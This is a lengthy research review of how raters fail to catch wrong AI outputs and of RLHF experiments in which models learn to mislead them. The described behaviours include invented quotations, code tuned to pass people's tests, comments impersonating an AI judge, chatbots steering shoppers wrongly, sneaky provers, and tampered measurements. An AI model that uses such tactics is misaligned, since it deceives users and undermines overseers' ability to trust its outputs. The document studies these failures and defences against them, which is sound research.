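| Correction | −22.5 points | −2.5 points |
| Estimated share correct | 50% | 50% |
| Margin of error with ratings and checks | ±6.1 points | ±2.8 points |
| Margin of error with the 400 checks alone | ±4.9 points | ±4.9 points |

When raters are good, combining their ratings with 400 checks is as informative as nearly 1,200 checks alone. The ratings add more noise than information if raters are poor, and the developer would do better to ignore them. Giving those ratings less weight would avoid the loss but gain very little. This correction uses fresh checks on the current policy's answers, so it does not rely on error rates from an earlier model, as the correction based on known values of t and f does. But the checked and unchecked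 answers must come from the same distribution, and raters must not know which answers the developer will check.

Correcting the average reward does not correct the reward for any single answer. Subtracting 22.5 points from every reward leaves the differences between answers unchanged, so it does not change what the policy learns. A more refined correction would set each answer's reward to its probability of being correct given the rater's verdict. In the example with poor raters, that is 55% for an accepted answer and 36% for a rejected one. But a wrong answer that convinced the rater would still get the same reward as a correct answer that the rater accepted.

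Correcting individual rewards requires the truth about individual answers. One way to get by with a sample is to pay

verdict + (truth − verdict)/q

for a checked answer and the plain verdict for an unchecked one. Averaged over the chance of a check, every answer then earns what it deserves. At q = 5%, however, a convincing mistake earns 1 when it escapes and −19 when it does not, and a correct answer that the rater rejected earns +20 if checked. Moya and colleagues warn that small sampling probabilities make such corrections noisy, and that their guarantee does not extend to accepted answers with no chance of a check. GRPO's scaling would also cut the −19 down to size.

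### Keeping raters careful

Raters may accept wrong answers because they skim. Peer prediction is a way to discourage skimming without knowing the truth. It pays raters according to how their reports compare with other raters' reports. But raters can also agree on something superficial, as Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Students grading each other's essays, for example, could all grade by length. The paper proves that when the designer doesn't know how raters' judgements are distributed, a payment scheme that uses only their reports cannot guarantee that honest, careful grading is the arrangement that pays everyone best. Raters of AI answers could similarly all reward a confident tone. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar concern about raters who make no effort to tell truthful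 answers from authoritative-sounding ones.

The simplest alternative is to pay a fixed amount for unchecked judgements and, for checked ones, an amount that depends on agreement with a trusted evaluator. By Gao and colleagues' analysis, careful work becomes worthwhile when

share of judgements checked ≥ cost of careful reading / extra payment that it earns on a checked judgement.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, a rater values the effort of reading an answer carefully at 5 cents, and the rater earns $1 for each checked judgement that matches the truth. A careful rater who accepts 97% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones matches the truth 95.3% of the time. A rater who accepts everything unread matches it 90% of the time. Reading carefully therefore earns an extra 5.3 cents per check on average, so the developer would have to check about 94% of judgements to make it worth the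 rater's effort.

Gao and colleagues use a payment rule that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is estimated by comparing the rater's verdict on one item with the truth about another. Under this rule, accepting everything earns nothing on average and careful reading earns about 14 cents, so the required share falls to 36%. Raising the stakes to $5 would lower it to about 7%.

Their main result is that adding peer prediction for the unchecked judgements to this simple scheme never reduces the number of checks needed, and may increase it. Under peer prediction, if everyone else grades by length, a rater who reads carefully gives up the reward for agreeing with them, so the spot checks have to make up for that loss as well as the effort of reading. With fixed pay, careful work can be the best choice whatever the others do.

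The result rests on assumptions that fit some rating work better than others. It assumes that raters share a superficial signal they can observe without effort, that careful reading takes a fixed amount of effort, and that trusted evaluators may be noisy but not biased. The comparison counts only checks and ignores the cost of rewards, which is reasonable for grades or points but not for wages. It also covers only schemes in which, if there were no checks and careful reading took no effort, everyone could grade by the superficial signal and earn more than by grading honestly. Gao and colleagues show that this is true of all the peer-prediction schemes they knew of that don't require knowledge of how judgements are distributed, provided that the superficial signal is evenly spread over the possible grades and, for some schemes, that the scoring rule is symmetric.

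Xu and colleagues dispute the general claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They note that a few checks would be enough if punishments were harsh, but that raters' pay usually cannot go below zero. They also let effort vary continuously and pay raters by rank. In earlier simulations of this kind, some peer-prediction schemes did about as well as spot checks on 20% of tasks, as long as raters were already working fairly hard. But their model assumes that raters honestly report what they observe, and they use it to test whether one rater gains by slacking a little while the others keep working. It does not cover the case that worried Gao and colleagues, where all raters settle on the same superficial signal.

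Companies can mix questions with known answers into raters' ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) concludes that these questions should have highly certain answers and look like the rest. It also finds that raters who respond strategically to a bonus are harder to monitor. The error of an ordinary statistical test falls exponentially with the number of checked samples n, but with these raters it falls only at the rate 1/√(n log n). Checking 400 of their samples instead of 100 would therefore cut the error by a factor of only about 2.3.

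The industry usually checks raters by comparing their judgements with experts', but this can require many samples when preferences have no clear right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes testing whether raters are consistent with themselves. This can expose someone who clicks at random, but it misses a rater who falls for the same false claim twice. If raters lack the time or knowledge to find the mistake, no payment scheme can lower f much either.

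### Missing, unrepresentative and wrong gold labels

Some tasks, such as giving career advice or judging an essay, have no right answer to look up, and experts who assess the answers may be fooled by the same things as the raters. If the developer leaves such tasks out of the sample, the audit's results apply only to checkable ones. Suppose a third of a model's wrong answers are on checkable tasks, and raters accept 20% of those and 70% of the rest. Then f is about 53%, but even a perfect audit of the checkable tasks would put it at 20%. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 53%.

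Questions with checkable answers can differ from the rest of the work in kind as well as difficulty. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished research problems whose answers were easy to verify but hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. The researchers stress that such concrete calculations come late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and a worthwhile question. They also found such problems harder to construct in some fields than in others.

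Their evaluation also shows how gold labels can fail. The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the reference solutions. Once the experts corrected these, all the disputed answers proved right. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems whose wording left a convention open, so the grading key allows for the different choices the agents made.

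These mistakes matter more as models improve, because wrong answers become rare while the errors in the labels remain. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong and raters accept 5 of them, so the true f is 25%. If the gold labels also mark 29 of the 980 correct answers as wrong, and raters accept 26 of those, the developer will count 31 false positives among 49 supposedly wrong answers and put f at 63%. The raters would look far worse than they are, because 26 of the 31 counted false positives are correct answers they were right to accept.

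Wrong labels also weaken deterrence. If a check marks a correct answer as wrong with probability e, a checked correct answer earns 1 − e − eL on average. With L = 5, that falls from 1 to 0.4 at e = 10% and reaches zero at about 17%, so a heavy penalty requires very reliable labels. A check can also pass a wrong answer, as a test suite with gaps might. If this happens 20% of the time and a passed answer earns 1, the minimum q at f = 0.65, h = 0.3 and L = 1 rises from 21% to 28%. More checking will not deter a kind of mistake that always passes.

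Chandra and colleagues caught the errors in their reference solutions by taking the disagreements back to the experts. But a developer who rechecks only the answers marked wrong can only raise the model's score. To find wrong answers that were marked right, the developer also has to recheck a sample of the answers marked right.

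## Training experiments on whether approval-seeking raises rater error

Wen and colleagues tested whether training for approval makes people accept more wrong answers. They trained small language models against stand-ins for human approval, had people judge outputs from before and after training, and compared the verdicts with gold labels. After training, people accepted far more of the wrong outputs. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and argued that flaws in the setup may explain much of this increase. The main flaw they found was missing information, so the dispute bears on how much information a reward must be based on.

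### Two tasks and three rewards

The question-answering task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The researchers kept two answer options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, so guessing succeeds half the time. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. The policy, based on LLaMA-2-7B, had to choose an option and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. The policy for this task was based on Deepseek-Coder-7B, and its programs counted as correct only if they passed every test.

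An automatic substitute for human verdicts supplied the reward in each of three setups:

- The task-specific reward for question answering came from a model trained on about 8,500 human judgments of argued answers.
- The general reward for question answering came from a model trained on about 38,700 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two AI responses.
- The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 if it did not.

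The programming reward imitates how people check code. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. The full test suite correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

For the main study, 35 freelancers judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced an output. They gave their confidence on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance, so "unsure" counted as rejection.

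Each task used 250 questions. On 200 of them, the two versions of the model were either both right or both wrong, with these two groups balanced. On the other 50, only one version was right. The researchers reweighted the results to represent the full mix of questions, but calculated the false positive rate only from questions that both versions got wrong. A change in that rate therefore can't come from the trained model getting different questions wrong.

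### More approval, mostly for wrong outputs

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Overall rater error | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

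Correctness barely changed. For the general reward, Chandna and colleagues reported about 52% before training and 50% after, no better than chance.

If correctness did not change, nearly all the added approval went to wrong outputs. Under that assumption, the share of outputs that were wrong but accepted grew by half the sum of the increases in approval and rater error, or about 11, 8 and 14 percentage points in the three setups. The share that was right and accepted changed by about −5, +1 and 0 points. Under the task-specific reward, raters also rejected some correct answers that they would have accepted before.

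The 58.5% error rate is especially bad because it means raters accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. When half the answers are correct, t − f (the gap between how often raters accept correct and wrong answers) equals one minus twice the error rate. Under the task-specific reward, this gap fell from 0.14 to −0.17. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, training on such verdicts would amplify wrong answers. Under the general reward, the gap shrank from 0.18 to 0.04, which would leave new ratings almost useless as a training signal.

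The increases in false positive rates are unlikely to be due to chance. The rates are based on roughly 100 questions per setup. Assuming one independent verdict per question, each increase has a margin of error of about 13 points, so all three are distinguishable from zero, but their size is uncertain. Error rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of individual raters in the three setups, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. Raters also worked at least as hard on the trained models' outputs. They spent their full three minutes on the answers and an average of 558 seconds on each program, compared with 540 before training.

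### How the wrong outputs persuaded people

Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. On a question about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, the original model defended the wrong answer with general reasoning about publishers' costs. The trained model defended the same answer with invented quotations full of dollar figures, and a rater agreed because of the statistics. In other cases, the trained model quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. These are harder to dismiss because a rater who checks the text will find them there.

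The trained model also contradicted itself less. The original model sometimes defended one option at the start and the other at the end, which revealed the mistake. Its faulty causal reasoning was also easier to spot. After training, more raters accepted wrong answers with complete confidence.

In programming, the trained model's faulty code often passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full test suite but failed the rater's first test, while the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the suite but every test the rater tried. Those tests were not used in training, so the model had learned something about the kind of test people write. Its incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which these programs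 often passed. The code also had fewer of the obvious errors that raters tend to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs automatically, with a probe of the models' internal activations. A similar probe had detected deliberately planted faults in another model almost perfectly, but theirs did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval.

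### The same training with the truth as the reward

Reinforcement learning might raise the false positive rate whatever it rewards, for example by making all outputs more fluent. To check this, the researchers trained the models on the gold labels instead and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had under the approval rewards. So most of the earlier increase came from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning itself.

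The comparison is cleaner for programming, where raters became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better. In question answering, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so it did not train the policy to improve its arguments. The arguments were unconvincing, and many raters answered "unsure". Those responses count as rejections, so they keep the false positive rate low even though raters are no better at telling right from wrong, and they also cause correct answers to be rejected. Rewarding the truth removed the incentive to persuade but did not produce answers that people could check.

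### What the reward model and the policy could not see

Chandna and colleagues found that in both question-answering setups, the reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. This is an extreme form of the hidden-information problem, with the reward model in the place of the rater who sees only a log.

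The policy was also missing most of the story, because the code cut each text to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, and it judged the shortened version insufficient to determine the answer for 88.6% of training questions and 86.4% of validation questions. These estimates should be roughly right, since GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of those questions correctly, respectively, when it had the full texts. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

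The policy therefore had little chance of earning more reward by being right, since it seldom had the evidence and the reward model could not have distinguished a right answer from a wrong one anyway. Unsurprisingly, training improved the arguments but did not change how often the answers were correct.

Chandna and colleagues reran the setup with the general reward to see what would happen with better information. Using roughly the original code, they found that reward rose and accuracy slipped, as in the original experiment. They then replaced LLaMA-2-7B with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which can read much longer texts, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also rewrote the prompts to make the policy reason before choosing an answer and to tell the reward model to distrust any quotation not marked as an exact match with the story. With these changes, accuracy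 rose to about 70%, and reward hacking, which they defined as reward going up while accuracy goes down, disappeared.

The size of the improvement is unclear because the critics give two starting points. They report in a note that accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in an appendix that it rose from 36% to 70%. Guessing would score 50%, so a start at 36% suggests that many early outputs contained no usable answer. The critics mention that some outputs hit the length limit before reaching one. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from learning the answer format.

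In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories and the reward model that saw no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward hacking was still absent. The full text therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to stop the hacking, even though the critics' summary attributes it entirely to the missing text. They had too little computing power to test the model and prompts separately.

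The critics' definition of reward hacking does not count cases where reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, yet in those cases the policy may still be learning to make wrong answers more convincing. Only human verdicts could show whether this happened, and the critics did not repeat the human study. Even in the successful run, about 30% of answers were wrong, and nobody measured how many of those a person would have accepted. Overall rater error would probably fall if the policy were right 70% of the time, but the false positive rate could have risen or fallen.

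The critics found milder problems in the programming task, which they did not rerun. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect in the programming task.

### The reply, and what survives

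Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique. On intention, they say they built flaws into the reward to simulate flawed supervision, but never prompted the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They regard the effect on people as unintended because the policy was trained against the reward models and then fooled people it had never encountered. On realism, they argue that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because people with little time cannot check a long article either, and because earlier studies had also used judges who could not read the story.

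Whether the deception was intended matters little for rater error, because a developer who unknowingly trains on a blind reward gets the same policy as a researcher who does so on purpose.

The paper's own results give the argument about realism some support. Before any training for approval, raters who had three minutes to search a 5,000-token passage were wrong about 41% to 43% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. But they still accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones, by about 14 to 18 percentage points, and a reward model that imitated them well would have passed some of that preference on to the policy. Without the passage, the reward could favor correct answers only to the extent that they also sounded more convincing.

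The precedent is weaker than the reply suggests. In the earlier studies, debaters could show the blind judge certified quotations from the story, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. This gave the judge some evidence that a debater could not fake. Wen and colleagues' reward models had no such check, so they did not penalise the policy for inventing quotations. The paper's list of training inputs leaves out the passage, but the paper never discusses this, and readers could easily assume that the reward was based on the same evidence the raters had.

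The raters did accept the wrong outputs more often, and the critique doesn't change those counts. But in the question-answering experiment, the policy mostly could not answer correctly and the reward could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the results are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF raises the false positive rate. The programming result, an 18-point rise in the false positive rate, deserves more weight because passing two easy tests is weak but real evidence that a program works, and the policy saw about two thirds of the problems in full.

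The critics' last two runs may offer the most useful comparison in the dispute, though neither side set out to make it. Both runs used the same new model and prompts, but the policy and the reward model could read the story in only one of them. Accuracy ended at about 70% in that run and near 50% in the other. Because the policy and the reward model both had the full text in the same run, we can't tell from these runs how much of the gain came from a better-informed reward.

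Showing a judge more text does not guarantee better verdicts, though. In an experiment with an AI judge, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) replaced the source text with one from a different question. The judge flagged 76% of errors, up from 61% with no source, but it also raised 69% more false alarms on error-free answers. A developer who tracked only the errors caught would have mistaken this indiscriminate flagging for an improvement.

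### Later tests on stronger models

The closest later tests on stronger models use AI judges instead of human raters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes that said it was. The critics' main objection to the earlier study doesn't apply here, because the trained model had everything it needed to solve the problems and the judge saw the whole question and the full written solution, though not the trained model's private reasoning.

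Accuracy on new problems rose, peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept climbing. The judge's verdicts also became less reliable. A policy rewarded for matching the reference answers peaked at 77.3%. The judge solved only about 67% of such problems on its own. So a judge that sees everything relevant can still reward convincing mistakes if it cannot reliably work out the answer itself.

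Not all of the tricks would work on people. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, which a human rater would probably notice. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Other habits seem more likely to work on people, such as using authoritative language, skipping steps and declaring the problem itself flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The study does not report a false positive rate, and a rate for this judge would not apply to people.

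Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to get high scores from the judge carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did. A policy trained with verified answers earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, but the difference was small for a policy trained with the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If human raters are similar, a modest number of questions on which they are easily fooled could teach a policy tricks that work on many others. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge was asked to choose the better of two solutions, the usual format in RLHF.

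Outputs that persuade one judge can also persuade another. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies that were trained with one AI judge and learned to produce adversarial outputs, which also scored highly with a separate gold-standard judge and on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark. A high score from a second AI judge is therefore weak evidence that the first was not fooled. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines the outputs themselves. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements all became more common. These results are consistent with rising rater error but do not measure it, since a rater may notice vague wording and still be satisfied with the answer.

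Adding a critic to the training reduced the problem for AI judges. In another version of the Gemini experiment, the policy also learned to write short critiques of its own solutions, and its reward for a critique was higher when the judge had less confidence in the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level as training continued. This required limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, critiques grew long and the critic persuaded the judge to reject almost every solution, right or wrong. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic learned to bluff and to invent quotations from the solution.

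*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an earlier study that used reading-comprehension questions, also found that having an opponent mattered. AI judges became more accurate when the models had trained to win debates, but not when the models had trained only to persuade, without an opponent.

The best evidence on how critics affect the false positive rate comes from fixed outputs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared AI judges who heard only the model defending its answer with judges who also heard an independent critic. In three of five pairings of models, the critic lowered the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points and left the false negative rate roughly unchanged. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers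 from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

Training on a judge's approval doesn't always lower accuracy, at least not quickly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a model for 100 steps on verdicts from an AI judge whose stated confidence matched how often it was right. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key. On the harder AIME problems, the judge-trained model did slightly better on the 2024 set and slightly worse on the 2025 set. But accuracy in the Gemini experiment also rose before it fell, so 100 steps may have been too few to show a decline, and a developer without gold labels couldn't tell when to stop.

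## Training experiments that reward later outcomes or verified answers

When a rater has to guess whether advice will work out, an AI can win approval by making her too optimistic. Hindsight feedback delays the rating until she has seen an outcome. If a task has a known answer, developers can reward the model for getting it right. Both approaches change what training rewards, so they may reduce convincing mistakes without making raters any better at spotting them. Most of the experiments measured only the model's performance, so they don't show whether raters improved.

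### Rating advice after its outcome

*RLHS* separates two ways of valuing advice. Suppose a customer talks to a shopping chatbot and then takes an action a, such as buying a television. Let U(s, a) be how well this turns out for her if s is the true state of the world. Then

foresight value = Σ b(s) · U(s, a)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) · U(s, a),

where b(s) is the probability she gives to s after the conversation, and w(s) is the probability that a simulator gives to s without seeing the conversation. A rating on the spot reflects the foresight value, which the chatbot can raise by changing b. It cannot change w.

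Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a suitable one is worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. The television on offer has a 20% chance of being suitable. If the chatbot convinces her the chance is 90%, she buys it. The foresight value, based on her belief, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value, based on the actual chance, is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the chatbot answers honestly, she buys nothing and both values are 0. The misleading answer therefore earns more reward than the honest one in training on foresight, but less in training on hindsight.

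The researchers tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation concerned three options with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see every feature, but the customer had to ask. True utility was 0 if the customer chose nothing and −1 if the chosen option lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was

lowest price of a suitable option / price paid.

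A customer who paid $1,860 for a suitable television when another cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and raters and simulated the outcomes. It also supplied 10,000 training comparisons in each setting. With partial hindsight, the rater received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement, and with full hindsight received all of it. The table gives shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) is the method without a separate reward model.

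| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, because only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero. Yet the customers' satisfaction was about 4.9 on the original five-point scale. Partial hindsight lowered satisfaction to about 3.8 but made utility positive. In the restaurant and course settings, ordinary RLHF also raised immediate satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight training raised utility. The researchers report that full hindsight aligned satisfaction with utility in the shopping setting.

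With partial hindsight, a rater sees only the outcome of the option the customer chose, so the rater cannot penalise a chatbot for misleading her about the others. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three options were known to have them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told her that only the $950 model did. She bought it and it met her requirement, so she had no reason to learn that the cheaper one also had them. Her utility was 0.81, much higher than it would have been with an unsuitable dishwasher.

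### How wrong can the simulator be?

The researchers argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. This holds in the television example up to a point. If the simulator put the chance of 8K at 40% instead of 20%, the sales talk would still score −0.2, but at 60% it would score +0.2 and training would favour it again. Training would also teach the chatbot to steer customers towards whatever the simulator consistently overrated, such as a particular brand.

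In the experimental test, shown in the third row of the table, the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes. Utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and both results are far above −0.71. But these outcomes were simple, usually whether a product had one required feature, and the study does not report how often either simulator got them wrong. The outcomes of medical or financial advice would be much harder to simulate.

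The mathematical guarantee in *RLHS* concerns how far ahead the rater sees. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, and rewards at any one step differ by at most D. Stopping after N steps then changes the estimated difference between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) · D / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight and about 0.05 with 50. The proof does not cover the damage done when a simulator predicts those steps wrongly.

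### What happened when people took the advice

The researchers also recruited 200 people online. Each took part in one of ten shopping scenarios, with answers prepared by a chatbot trained with either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product.

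| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The reported averages and standard deviations imply that about half of the first group bought an unsuitable product, compared with roughly 6% to 15% of the second. This large benefit came from the second chatbot misleading people less. It isn't evidence that people became harder to fool, because they couldn't check the chatbot's claims and their first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots. The improvement was also measured on only ten scenarios, so it is less certain than you would expect with 200 participants.

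People corrected their ratings once they knew the outcome, which supports collecting ratings later. But the training used an artificial rater instead of human ratings. To check that rater, the researchers compared its choices in ten other scenarios with the majority choice of 30 people per scenario, and the two matched in all ten. That result is still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 74%, and a majority choice doesn't show how often individuals were wrong.

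### Right answers that people cannot check

A developer who knows the right answers can reward them directly instead of relying on hindsight. But rewarding the final answer, as Wen and colleagues did when they trained a question-answering model on true correctness, doesn't train the policy to explain that answer clearly.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, using a program to check each final answer. As training on correctness alone continued, the model solved more problems, but it began solving each one in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems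 the model could not reliably solve, where developers most need dependable raters.

To preserve legibility, meaning how easily someone can check a solution, the researchers set up a game between a "prover" that writes solutions and a much smaller "verifier" that scores them. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns from the known answers to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using samples from the starting model and from provers of earlier rounds.
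2. The prover learns to play two roles. As a helpful prover, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it earns reward for solutions that are incorrect but convince the verifier.

The sneaky solutions expose weaknesses in the verifier, which is trained on those solutions in the next round. The researchers prove that, in an idealised version where provers can follow any fixed rule, an equilibrium exists exactly when the verifier can accept every solution from the helpful prover, all of which are correct, and reject every incorrect solution. This result is not guaranteed for real networks.

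The results depended on the reward and the verifier's size. One version of the reward always ranked a solution that fitted the role above one that didn't, however convincing they were. Under this reward, the two roles quickly developed different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style, which indicated little about correctness. A version that first required a solution to be more convincing than average worked better, and by the last round a small classifier could hardly tell the two roles apart. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It was unstable with a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

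In the main human test, 75 contractors gave 15,983 judgments on balanced sets of correct and incorrect solutions, again with 45 seconds for each. Their accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions improved over the rounds and ended about where it had been for the starting model. The helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model, but fewer than the model trained on correctness alone. The researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax and suggest that it might shrink if one model solved the problem freely and another rewrote the solution for a reader.

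This is direct evidence about people, but average accuracy does not give the false positive rate. If half the solutions are correct, an accuracy of 80% could come from raters who accept 95% of correct solutions and 35% of wrong ones, or from raters who accept 65% and 5%. The contractors also had to judge the whole solution, while the gold label depended only on the final answer, so a contractor who rejected a solution for a bad step would have been counted as wrong if its final answer was right.

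The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. In a pilot, ten contractors found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. In the same pilot, the researchers tested models rewarded only for convincing a verifier, which was retrained on true labels each round. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit, but contractors' accuracy did not change significantly, which suggests that improving the verifier does not necessarily help people judge solutions.

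### Trusted labels for the easy cases only

Kirchner and colleagues had the correct answer to every problem, but more often developers can establish the truth only for simple cases. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets that represent this situation. Each example has several measurements that are supposed to show success. They are always right on trusted examples, but on the others they sometimes all indicate success when the task has failed, a case called a fake positive. In one dataset, short programs move a diamond in or out of a vault, and three measurements test whether an object is hard, whether it is shiny and whether its printed description contains "Diamond". A program can produce a fake positive by stealing the diamond, leaving a hard rock and altering the other two tests.

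The researchers aimed to train a detector that separates real successes from fake ones without true labels for the untrusted examples. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. For comparison, they also trained a model on the true labels.

| Dataset | Trusted share of training data | How detectors did |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 20%, simple operations | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
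| Stories about an AI with a profit target | 11%, simply written stories | The best was well short of training on true labels |
| Properties of a text | 25%, a limited set of conditions | Better than the baselines, still well short |
| Correctness of a program | 10%, functions of four lines or fewer | No technique closed much of the gap |

One of the best approaches looked for signs of disagreement among the measurements, on the theory that failed tampering would cause it. Training detectors on the trusted examples alone was unreliable, and in the story dataset some of these detectors scored below 0.5, meaning they ranked fake successes above real ones more often than not. The approaches worked least well on the programs, which most resemble ordinary AI work.

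These experiments tested detectors on fixed examples. They did not include a policy that was learning to tamper, or measure human error. They still show why labels on easy cases are less useful than labels from random spot checks, which would include some hard cases.

Other early work was more encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that a model given third-grade problems as examples did almost as well on college problems as one given college problems. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained reward models on easy tasks and used those reward models to supervise another model on harder tasks. Both papers used labels only for easy tasks and measured success by the model's accuracy on hard ones.

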